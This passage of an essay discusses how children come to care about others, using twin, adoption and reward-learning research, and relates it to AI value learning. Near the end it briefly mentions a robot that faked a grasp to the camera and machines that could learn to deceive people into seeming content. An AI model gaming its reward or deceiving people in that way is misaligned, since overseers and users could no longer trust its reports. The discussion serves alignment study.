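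*Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports that the real figure was 67 per cent. Conduct problems also seem to be more heritable in callous children than in others, according to Viding and Pingault (2016) in *Can Positive Parental Reinforcement Counter Genetic Risk for Callous-Unemotional Behavior?* Teachers' ratings have a weakness here, because a teacher may confuse identical twins in her class or think of them as a unit.

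Mothers' ratings gave similar results. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) followed 8,958 pairs of twins from age 7 to 16. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5 per cent of the variation in these traits at seven, but only 43.6 per cent of the variation in how they later changed. Children's environments therefore seem to affect how their callousness changes more than how callous they are at seven.

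Different children may become callous for different reasons. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, describe a hypothesis that callous children with little anxiety owe their traits mainly to genes, while anxious ones have adapted to adversity such as maltreatment. The deprived Romanian adoptees who may have learned to switch off their feelings would belong to the anxious group. Averaging heritability across all callous children could hide this difference.

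### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that most people have a mechanism that makes them draw back when they see someone in distress, and that this mechanism works poorly in psychopaths. He took the idea from ethologists, who had described animals that stop attacking when their opponent shows submission. A dog, for example, may stop fighting when the other dog bares its throat.

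Suppose a boy grabs a girl's doll and she bursts into tears. Her tears set off the mechanism, so he hesitates and finds the experience unpleasant. In effect, her distress punishes him for grabbing. After this happens several times, he begins to associate the unpleasant feeling with grabbing. The mere thought of taking somebody's toy then makes him uneasy, and he is less likely to do it. He comes to see grabbing as bad, whatever the teacher says. Wearing pyjamas to school makes nobody cry, so he never learns to feel the same way about that.

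In Blair's theory, children inherit a dislike of other people's distress, which acts as a primary punishment, and through ordinary conditioning they learn to dislike particular acts associated with it. The theory is therefore a version of the social-drive account, although it implies that children could acquire much of their morality through reinforcement.

Blair's mechanism does not explain all of moral judgment. Shaun Nichols objects that an earthquake victim's tears also upset us, but we do not think anyone has done wrong. So to judge that an act is wrong, a child needs something besides an aversion to distress, such as rules about what people may do. The abused toddlers who beat crying children also seem to count against Blair's account, because the crying should have stopped them. He could reply that their fear or anger had overridden the mechanism.

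Blair tested his explanation of moral rules by interviewing psychopaths and other inmates in British secure hospitals. As he had predicted, the psychopaths did not distinguish properly between moral and conventional offences. But they treated conventional offences as moral ones, when we might have expected them to treat moral offences, such as hitting, as conventional. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues tried to remove this incentive by telling prisoners how many offences on a list most people considered morally wrong and asking them to identify those offences. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. Like some abused preschoolers, they may have known the rules without caring about them.

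### Blind to distress, or slow to learn?

There is better evidence that callous people react weakly to distress. In 1997 Blair and his colleagues measured how much men sweated while looking at pictures. Psychopathic offenders reacted less than other offenders to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures, such as a pointed gun. In 2008 Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of children and teenagers who were looking at faces. In those with callous-unemotional traits and serious behaviour problems, the amygdala, a region involved in learning about danger, responded less to frightened faces than in healthy children. The researchers found no such difference for angry faces.

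Children with little guilt or empathy may not notice other people's distress. Mark Dadds and his colleagues reported in 2006 that boys with these traits were poor at recognising fear in faces, but did much better when told to look at the eyes. A boy who seldom looks at people's eyes will miss many of the signs that he has upset them. He may therefore lack an inherited tendency to attend to those signs rather than a capacity to care.

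Callous people also learn poorly from some kinds of punishment. In 1957 David Lykken gave people a maze made of levers. At each step one lever was correct, and one of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopaths learned the correct route about as well as anyone, but were worse at avoiding the levers that shocked them. In games where players mostly win points at first and then mostly lose them, children with psychopathic features and little anxiety also tend to keep playing for too long.

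Each problem could produce the other. A boy who is unmoved by crying doesn't find it punishing to make people cry, so he goes on doing it. A boy who finds crying unpleasant but learns badly from unpleasant outcomes will go on doing it too. Poor learning could also explain why the first boy is unmoved. On the reinforcement-only and associative accounts, other people's distress upsets us because it has accompanied our own suffering, so a boy who is slow to form such associations would never come to mind it much. His callousness would then result from a failure of ordinary learning, and would not show that anybody inherits a dislike of other people's distress.

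The normal reaction to threatening pictures is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because people also learn to be upset by pointed guns. A 1970 experiment by Frank Schmauk raises a similar problem. Psychopaths in it were slow to learn to avoid shocks or an experimenter's disapproval, but learned well when their mistakes cost them money. A general failure to learn from punishment would have affected all three. But these were adults with long histories of crime, who may have stopped caring about an experimenter's opinion for many reasons.

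To separate the explanations, researchers would have to start with infants. They could measure how much infants reacted to a cry and to a matched siren, and how quickly they learned that a harmless tone came before an unpleasant puff of air. If a weak reaction to cries predicted later callousness among infants who learned about the tone equally well, that would favour Blair's explanation.

### Praise from an adoptive mother

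Callous children often have harsh parents, but as with abuse, shared genes or the children's own difficult behaviour could explain the link. In *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors*, Hyde and colleagues (2016) accounted for shared genes by studying 561 American children who had been adopted, typically two days after birth.

The biological mothers answered questions about crimes and other antisocial acts they had committed. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed many of the adoptive mothers for three minutes as they asked the children to tidy up, and counted remarks such as "good job" and "thanks for picking that up". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children on five signs of callousness, including a lack of guilt after misbehaving.

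Children whose biological mothers had been more seriously antisocial were slightly more callous, although these mothers had not raised them. A difference of one standard deviation in the mother's antisocial behaviour was associated with a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation in the child's callousness. The mother's history did not predict defiance or inattention in the child. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were less callous, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for the children's callousness at 18 months.

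The two influences also interacted. The standardised link between the biological mother's behaviour and the child's callousness was 0.24 when adoptive mothers gave little praise and 0.01 when they gave a lot. The inherited risk seemed to show in a child's behaviour mainly when the adoptive mother gave little praise.

A twin study of similar families could easily miss this. Identical twins share both the inherited risk and the mother, so the usual formulas would count most of the interaction as genetic, even if more praise could have prevented the problem.

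The adoption study also has weaknesses. Drugs or stress during the biological mother's pregnancy could affect her child without any genetic inheritance. Hyde and colleagues allowed for complications around birth, but that may not have accounted for all such effects. The adoptive mothers who gave the praise also rated the children, and a mother who praises her son readily may be reluctant to call him callous. A high count of praise may also partly reflect how cooperative the child already was, since a mother can only thank him for picking something up if he picks it up.

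The link between praise for tidying and guilt is also surprising. If reinforcement affected only the act it followed, these children should have become tidier but not kinder. Perhaps the praise was a sign of a warm relationship, which would fit Kochanska's finding that fearless toddlers develop a stronger conscience when they are close to their mothers. A reinforcement theorist could say that the children had learned to value their mothers' approval and so wanted to please them in other ways.

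Fearlessness may be part of what these children inherit. *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (Waller, Trentacosta et al., 2016), a second paper on the adoption study, reports that fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless children, who then tended to become callous. Positive parenting weakened this link. This finding is compatible with the reinforcement-only account, because fearlessness is a general trait. But children were also more callous if their biological mothers had little interest in being close to people, and fearlessness does not explain that. If the children inherited a weaker liking for company, they differed from others in how rewarding they found people, as the social-drive account predicts. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the researchers did not find that the children's own early friendliness linked their mothers'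 low interest in closeness to their callousness.

Identical twins provide another way to test the effect of parenting, since their genes can't explain differences between them. Mothers do treat identical twins differently. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, the correlation between identical ten-year-olds was 0.65 for their mother's warmth towards them but only 0.31 for her negativity. Studies of callousness that use such differences do not all agree. One by Viding and colleagues suggested that genes explained at least part of the link between callousness and harsh parenting, while Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018), in *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, concluded that parenting had an effect of its own. Even with identical twins, though, a mother may be harsher towards one because he is already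 more difficult.

Nobody knows how long the benefit of praise lasts. Viding and Pingault point out that environmental influences on conduct problems are often brief, and that other genes may become important as the brain matures. They also doubt that the result would transfer easily to other families, because the adoptive parents were mostly well off and had gone to great trouble to have a child. In ordinary families, a child at genetic risk often lives with a parent who has the same risk, so the children who most need praise may be the least likely to get it.

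## What the evidence requires of theories of value learning

In the American adoption study, an inherited risk of callousness showed mainly in children whose adoptive mothers seldom praised them. Any theory of value learning, the process by which a person or a machine comes to have or to infer values, has to explain how inheritance and experience can combine like this. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have also studied how children come to care about others, hoping to find out what a machine would need to do the same. They disagree about how much a learner has to inherit.

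### Where inheritance can enter

Models of reward learning typically adjust a value after each experience, by a rule like this:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the learned value of a situation, such as hearing a biscuit packet rustle. The reward that follows is r, which is negative for a punishment. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. Suppose a child values the rustle at 0.5 and then gets a biscuit worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises by a tenth of the difference, to 0.55. If she gets what she expected, r − V is zero and V stays the same.

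Inheritance could make her care about other people by affecting several parts of this rule, one of which is the reward, r. If another person's distress is a primary punishment, as Blair's theory implies, r is negative whenever she sees someone cry, even if nothing bad happens to her.

Attention matters because people can learn only about what they notice. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, gives the example of someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. Unless the spider first draws their attention away from the daydream, they will learn to be nervous of Taylor Swift. In the same way, a boy who seldom looks at people's eyes will learn little from the fear in them.

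A baby could also inherit a way of generalising. No two situations are identical, so every learner has to apply values learned in old situations to similar new ones. If her brain treats another baby's crying as much like her own, she will start out disliking both.

Finally, her learning rate, α, could depend on what she is learning about. For Cook and Mineka's monkeys, α seems to have been high when snakes were paired with panic and close to zero when flowers were.

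Only an inherited social reward directly contradicts the reinforcement-only account. But a child who inherits a special interest in faces, or who learns unusually fast from other people's pain, already partly fits the social-drive account.

### Thirty cries

Suppose a baby has often been miserable while hearing herself cry. When she first hears another baby cry, she generalises from her own misery and values the sound at −0.6, on a scale where her own distress is −1. Her learning rate is 0.1. These numbers are invented to illustrate how differently the same early dislike could develop.

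If nothing good or bad happens to her when the other baby cries, r is 0 each time. The first cry changes the value to −0.6 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.6), or −0.54. Each further cry moves it another tenth of the way to 0. After 30 cries it is about −0.025, and she has learned that other babies' crying predicts almost nothing good or bad for her.

In a nursery, though, a loud noise or a late feed may upset several babies at once. Suppose that one cry in five coincides with distress of her own, so that r is −1 then and 0 otherwise. The average r is −0.2. Each coincidence lowers the value and each uneventful cry moves it back toward 0, so it mostly stays between about −0.1 and −0.3.

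If hearing the cry is itself a primary punishment of −0.5, and nothing else is distressing her, r is −0.5 each time. The value then settles at −0.5 and stays there, however many more cries she hears.

| Cries heard | Nothing else happens | One cry in five coincides with her own distress (average) | The cry is a primary punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10 | −0.21 | −0.34 | −0.53 |
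| 30 | −0.03 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

A single test could easily mislead a researcher. After ten cries, a dislike that is fading to zero would be at −0.21, about the level at which coincidences would keep a dislike permanently. In a slow learner, with a learning rate of 0.01, a fading dislike would still be at −0.44 after 30 cries, and the researcher might mistake it for an inherited one.

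Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by testing babies a few weeks old, who have already heard plenty of crying. When each baby is fed, warm and calm, they would play it short recordings of other babies crying, at least 30 in total. If the dislike had already faded, the babies would hardly react even to the first recordings. If they had learned it because crying coincided with their own distress, they would react at first and then stop, because the recordings never came with that distress. If the dislike was inherited, they would keep reacting.

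Babies get bored with any repeated sound, so the researchers would need recordings of many different babies crying, and a comparison sound. They could pair a tone with puffs of air until babies disliked it about as much as the cries, then stop the puffs and play both. If the dislike of crying lasted much longer than the dislike of the tone, ordinary learning would be a poor explanation. Even then, babies might have learned the dislike and be slow to lose it, as adults are slow to lose a learned fear of angry faces. The recordings have to be short because a baby who starts crying is distressed herself, which would maintain the association between crying and distress.

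The rule also oversimplifies unlearning. Carruthers points out that when an animal stops responding to something that used to predict a reward, it has usually learned only that the thing is worthless here and now. If the reward comes back, the old value can return at once. A single number can't represent this. A baby whose dislike had shrunk to −0.025 might recover most of it the next time she and another baby were miserable together.

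### Does empathy come free with learning?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that generalisation alone can produce basic empathy. An animal can't try out every situation in advance, so it has to learn a reward model, which predicts from past experience how good or bad a new situation will be. The brain represents situations using general concepts, and "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" share most of theirs. Keeping separate concepts for oneself and for others would take about twice the storage and experience. The reward model therefore responds to her pain, to some extent, as if it were the animal's own. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and thinks it could arise in an animal whose rewards were all selfish.

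Like Heyes's theory, Millidge's does without social rewards, but it relies on similarity between situations, whereas hers relies on experiences that occur together. He predicts that people will feel the most empathy for those most like them, and that nearly all mammals will show some empathy. He cites experiments in which rats wouldn't pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. But a rat that inherited a dislike of other rats' squeals would also refuse to pull the lever, and natural selection could well have made humans care most about their relatives and allies. These findings fit his theory but don't favour it over the social-drive account.

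Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon correct the mistake. Tofu looks like feta, so a child who loves tofu may expect to like her first piece of feta, but after one bite she judges the two separately. A baby who likes being hugged might likewise be briefly pleased to see someone else get a hug, but nobody is touching her, so the reward doesn't come and the pleasure fades. Her case matches the one in the example above where the dislike shrinks to −0.025.

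A baby could learn to dislike her own crying and remain indifferent to another baby's, even though the two situations share a concept. Suppose she values a situation by adding up the values of its parts. Her own crying consists of "crying" and "me", and another baby's consists of "crying" and "her". If only her own crying goes with misery, she might end up valuing "crying" at −1/3, "me" at −2/3 and "her" at +1/3. Her own crying is then worth −1, while the other baby's is worth 0 because the positive value of "her" cancels the negative value of "crying".

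Millidge could answer that a baby does feel miserable when another baby cries. He thinks a separate system in the brain predicts bodily reactions such as flinching. When this system wrongly treats someone else's pain as a sign that pain is coming, it produces the flinch and an unpleasant feeling. If that feeling counts as a punishment, it confirms the mistake every time, so the mistake need not fade. Byrnes allows that something might protect the mistake from correction, but asks what mechanism evolved to do this. At that point both believe that humans inherit something that sustains empathy, but they disagree about how specialised it is.

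Infants' development gives some support to each account. Newborns' contagious crying seems to have mostly faded by three months. Byrnes would expect this if the crying came from a confusion that experience corrects, though the infants may simply have become better at staying calm. But concern for the person in distress keeps growing well into the second year. If it came only from the same confusion, it should have faded too.

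A defender of reinforcement alone has another explanation for why concern lasts. One reader of *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that in a very social species, other people's well-being often predicts one's own, especially for the young. A child is more likely to get dinner when her mother is happy. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits that stop being useful. Nobody let him drive as a boy, but he doesn't feel as an adult that driving is wrong. Likewise, if reinforcement alone made children care whether their parents are happy, they should stop caring once they are adults who can feed themselves.

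This argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because adulthood gives people a new reason to drive but doesn't remove their reason to be kind. Most adults still do better if the people around them like them. Reinforcement has more trouble explaining concern for people who can't affect us, such as a stranger on the news. A defender of reinforcement has to say that adults generalise from the people who matter to them, and then explain why years of getting nothing back from strangers don't correct the generalisation.

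### Social rewards that don't fade

Byrnes thinks that people inherit social rewards, and he has tried to work out how genes could supply them. This is difficult because each brain builds its own concepts from experience. Genes can't attach a punishment to "my friend is sad" when the brain cells that will come to represent it aren't fixed in advance.

Genes can, however, build crude detectors for cues such as faces, voices and eye contact. Byrnes proposes that when one of these detects a person, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings, so any feeling that comes to mind at that moment is probably the other person's. The hypothalamus and brainstem, old parts of the brain that manage drives such as hunger, hold no information about friends, but they do detect the brain's signals for pain and pleasure. They can therefore respond to the other person's apparent pain with a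 real punishment.

In this proposal, an internal friend-or-enemy setting determines the sign of the reward, so a friend's pain is punishing and an enemy's is pleasant. The effect is stronger when the person seems more important.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains how such a reward could survive when the friend is out of sight. Suppose that humans inherit a detector for spiders, and that seeing a spider is a primary punishment. If you close your eyes, the detector stops responding. You might stay afraid for a while by generalising from past sightings, but without any punishment you would soon learn that a spider you can't see is harmless. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this error by also generalising *before* the reward. It learns what usually triggers the detector, and then produces the punishment itself when you merely believe that a spider is near. A friend's suffering can be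 punishing in the same way when you only hear about it.

Byrnes calls this response to other people's feelings "Sympathy Reward". It makes people want to relieve suffering, but it also gives them a reason to look away, because either will stop the unpleasant feeling. This would help explain why children sometimes withdraw from someone's crying. He suggests that "Approval Reward", the pleasure of being liked and admired, helps keep people from looking away and also leads them to follow social norms. He thinks the same brain circuit produces both rewards, because the people whose feelings we notice most are often looking at us, and so are thinking about us.

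This is the most detailed version of the social-drive account, but nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes calls his specific examples of social instincts "much more new and speculative" than the rest of his theory. He mentions a finding that rats free trapped companions only if they feel friendly towards them, which fits a friend-or-enemy switch, but he admits that rats might just find a happy squeak rewarding. One reader of *Social drives 1* objected that a soldier can feel compassion for an injured enemy, which a simple switch doesn't allow. Another, discussing *Social drives 2*, pointed out that a wish for approval can explain why people keep enforcing a norm but not why they started. One reply was that the process may start from non-social causes, in which case general learning would play a larger part in morality than an inherited list of drives suggests.

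### Shards of value

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave inheritance a smaller role in their shard theory of human values (2022). They start from the same obstacle as Byrnes, that genes can't locate concepts a brain has yet to learn. They conclude that genes supply fairly simple rewards and general learning rules, and that people learn the rest from experience. When a toddler drinks juice and likes the sugar, the reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before, so seeing a juice pouch later makes her more likely to plan to get juice. Pope and Turner call such a learned influence a shard. Other shards form around friends, family and games. A person's values are the collection of these shards, each of which influences the person's plans when a situation activates it.

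A critic objected that twin studies and comparisons of DNA show genetic influences on people's biases and political attitudes, and that the genome must therefore do more to shape values than shard theory allows. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, and he doubted that genes contain any mathematics. Genes might instead affect how fast part of the brain learns, or how its cells are connected at the start.

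Turner's reply is right, because inherited differences in learning can make a learned reaction heritable. If one pair of identical twins had a learning rate of 0.1 and another pair had a rate of 0.05, then after 30 cries the first pair's dislike of crying would have faded to −0.03 and the second pair's to −0.13.

Pope and Turner's argument about genes also counts against some forms of inheritance more than others. An inherited belief that hurting people is wrong would need the concepts of hurting and of people, so if they are right, the moral-core account has to explain how infants get these concepts without learning them. An inherited dislike of the sound of crying needs only a detector for certain sounds. Chicks preferred moving figures facing each other before they had seen another animal, which suggests that genes can build detectors for social events too. Shard theory could include such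 detectors. In the discussion of the theory, Turner agreed with a reader who took it to include evolutionary nudges towards things like friendship. The theory is therefore not a reinforcement-only account, and the evidence for social rewards doesn't refute it.

### Coming to value what others say is good

In all these theories, children learn values from what happens to them. Carruthers describes a faster route, in which beliefs change feelings. People who expect a wine to be good because it is expensive enjoy it more, and the measured activity of their brains' reward systems changes accordingly. Patients who believe in a treatment often feel better even if it contains no medicine. He argues that humans have inherited an unusually strong tendency to respond this way, and that it helps children adopt the values of their community. In one study he cites, telling children that one imaginary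 group was good and another bad changed their automatic reactions to the groups, but repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not.

In the learning rule, a statement like "Thinfaces are bad" can change V without any r. Rewards then adjust V, as adults approve or disapprove of how the child acts on it. This would explain how children come to care about rules that hurt nobody when broken, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. It also weakens the claim that reward and punishment alone explain how children learn morality, although a child might believe adults only because believing them has been rewarded before.

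Carruthers's argument that this tendency is inherited is weaker. He reasons that if it were a by-product of general intelligence, cleverer people should show stronger placebo effects, and he knows of no evidence that they do. But he also describes the research on who responds to placebos as somewhat tangled, so there could be a connection that no one has established. The mechanism also can't explain the earliest signs of concern, because a three-month-old can't understand what anyone says is good.

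For those, Carruthers relies on inherited goodwill towards members of one's own group. He cites experiments in which five-year-olds preferred their teammates within minutes of joining a randomly chosen group, and a brain-imaging study in which adults' reward centres responded when a member of their group received something good. But reward centres respond to learned values as well as to primary rewards, so the study doesn't show that adults inherited the pleasure. Some of his other evidence is fragile, such as the toy-cube experiment and the hill experiment, which he acknowledges has failed to replicate.

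### Working out someone's values from what they do

A machine might not need to develop human values of its own if it could learn what people value and act on that. *Inverse* reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. Sarma and Hay (2016) explain in *Mammalian Value Systems* that the inverse approach appeals to alignment researchers because human values are too complicated to write down and a small omission could be disastrous. For example, a household robot that had information about nutrition but not about people's affection for their pets might cook the family's cat.

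The same behaviour always fits many different rewards. If every outcome is worth zero, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything a person does. Doubling every reward also leaves the best action unchanged.

More realistic alternatives can be just as hard to tell apart. The girl in the waiting room may hold out her toy bus because she finds it rewarding when the woman feels better, when the noise stops or when adults smile at her. If each of these rewards would lead her to offer the bus nine times in ten, watching her do it a hundred times would give an observer no reason to change his mind about which explanation is more likely.

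He would learn more by changing the situation. A girl who only wanted quiet would leave the room if she could. Developmental psychologists have been solving inverse reinforcement learning problems of this kind for decades, though few would call them that. Hepach and his colleagues did so when they had another adult pick up the man's crayon, but even they could not rule out every other explanation of the children's reactions. A machine that only watches people's everyday lives would seldom encounter such comparisons.

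An observer also has to guess how well people pursue what they want. A machine that assumed people always do what they value would conclude that the abused toddler whose patting turned into beating liked to hear the girl scream. To infer that he might have wanted to comfort her, it would have to take into account that fear and anger can overcome a child's intentions. It can't learn this from his behaviour without some idea of what he intended.

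So the observer must begin with assumptions. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues let an artificial agent assume that others resemble it. If it is drawn to green balls and another agent is drawn to red ones, it assumes that red balls are to the other agent what green balls are to it. It can then infer a single reward function for the other agent. The assumption removes the ambiguity, but it may be false. Byrnes points out that even sympathetic people make this mistake when they want someone else to be in a situation that they themselves would enjoy. A machine that has never been hungry or lonely has much less reason to assume that people resemble it.

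### Starting from the emotions of mammals

Sarma and Hay suggest a different starting assumption. They divide human values into values shared with other mammals, human thought, and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian part, they use the seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified in mammals' brains: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Care makes a mother tender towards her young, for example, and panic makes a young animal cry when it loses her.

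A machine that started from this list would already expect people to love their children and grieve for their friends. It would need fewer examples to work out the rest, so it could do less damage while learning. Sarma and Hay see human values as partly mammalian and partly cultural, and they imagine that such a machine could learn the cultural part from books, films and news.

The list might stop the robot from cooking the cat, but it covers little of morality. It includes rage as well as care, and a mother's tenderness towards her own young doesn't show how people think they should treat strangers. The list also doesn't explain why older children in some societies refuse to take more sweets than a partner. The robot would have to learn that from people.

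The list could also be wrong. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron warn that many published findings in several sciences have not held up when other researchers repeated the studies. They propose identifying the results that theories of human values most depend on and checking those first. The origin of emotions is one example. Panksepp thought that evolution built emotions into old parts of the brain, while the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct them from experience and social learning. If Barrett is right, a machine that assumed seven inherited emotional systems would start with a false picture of people.

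The hill experiment shows how wrong such an assumption could be. A designer who relied on the original paper would have programmed a machine to assume that nearly all infants prefer helpers, a preference that ManyBabies 4 did not find. Enough clear evidence could correct the error, but when people's behaviour fits several explanations, the machine would keep the one its designer had favoured.

### How tightly the evidence constrains these theories

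Theories of human value learning have to fit several findings that are more secure than infants' preference for helpers. Infants in very different places show concern for others before their second birthday, and that concern grows with age rather than fading. A theory that relies on early confusion between self and other must therefore add something that sustains the concern. This could be a social reward, a reaction that confirms itself, or other people's distress often coinciding with the child's own. The experiments on children don't yet show which of these it is.

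In Kochanska's studies, timid and bold toddlers also seemed to develop a conscience under different kinds of parenting, so a theory of value learning must allow the settings of the learning rule to vary between children.

Some psychopathic prisoners, and perhaps some abused preschoolers, seem to know moral rules without caring about them, so a theory has to explain why people care about the rules as well as how they know them. Nichols explains only how people know the rules, Blair and Byrnes explain why people care about them, and Carruthers tries to explain how knowing the rules can lead to caring about them.

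The evidence constrains theories of value learning only loosely. It counts against the idea that a learner's empathy comes from generalisation alone, but it is compatible with Byrnes's inherited drives, a version of shard theory with some social rewards, and Heyes's learned associations.

### What a machine would need

Some people fear that machines will lack whatever children inherit. A machine has no hypothalamus, and its developers choose its primary rewards. Millidge accepts that a sufficiently good planner could understand exactly what someone feels, be unmoved by it, and use the knowledge only to pursue its own goals. If people become decent partly because other people's pain is punishing to them, then a machine trained on other rewards might learn all about morality without caring about it, like those prisoners.

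One reply is that developers can supply the missing part directly, because they can decide what a machine's reward depends on, whereas evolution had to build social rewards out of crude detectors. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, argues for giving machines an intrinsic motive to maximise others' rewards, to counteract any motives to put themselves first. Defenders of shard theory add that developers have far more control over a machine's rewards than parents have over a child's.

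Training on what people write may help too. Millidge hopes that a machine that learns mostly from human text will describe human experiences in much the same terms as its own, so that its reward model extends to them. Byrnes's objection to empathy by default may also apply less strongly here. He stresses that mistaken values don't survive in brains because brains keep learning. If a machine stops learning when its developers release it, α is zero from then on, and any empathy left at the end of training will stay, along with its faults. A machine that keeps learning from experience could still lose its empathy.

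Choosing a reward is also hard because a developer, like the genes, can't attach it to people's welfare itself, only to something measurable. A critic of shard theory recalled a robot gripper that put its hand in front of the camera so that it appeared to have picked up an object. A machine rewarded when people *seem* content could likewise learn to deceive them. Children also have an incentive to deceive, but they grow up among people at least as clever as they are, who often catch them.

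Byrnes observes that sympathy alone gives us some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink without asking. He thinks we refrain mostly because we want other people's approval. If so, a machine whose only goal was to maximise our rewards would lack one of the motives that make sympathetic people safe to live with, even if it could measure happiness perfectly.

Studies of children can't settle whether a machine needs inherited concern for others, because they describe only one kind of learner. They show that some mixture of inheritance and upbringing usually produces people who care about others, though it sometimes fails. They don't show that this is the only mixture that works. Building a kind machine also wouldn't show how children become kind, just as Benton and Lapan's simulation didn't show how infants learn.

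Machines allow an experiment that nobody could perform on children. Researchers could train two copies of the same system in the same simulated nursery, making other agents' distress punishing for only one of them. They could then continue training both among agents whose suffering brought the copies no other penalty, and see whether the copy that didn't find distress punishing stopped reacting to it.
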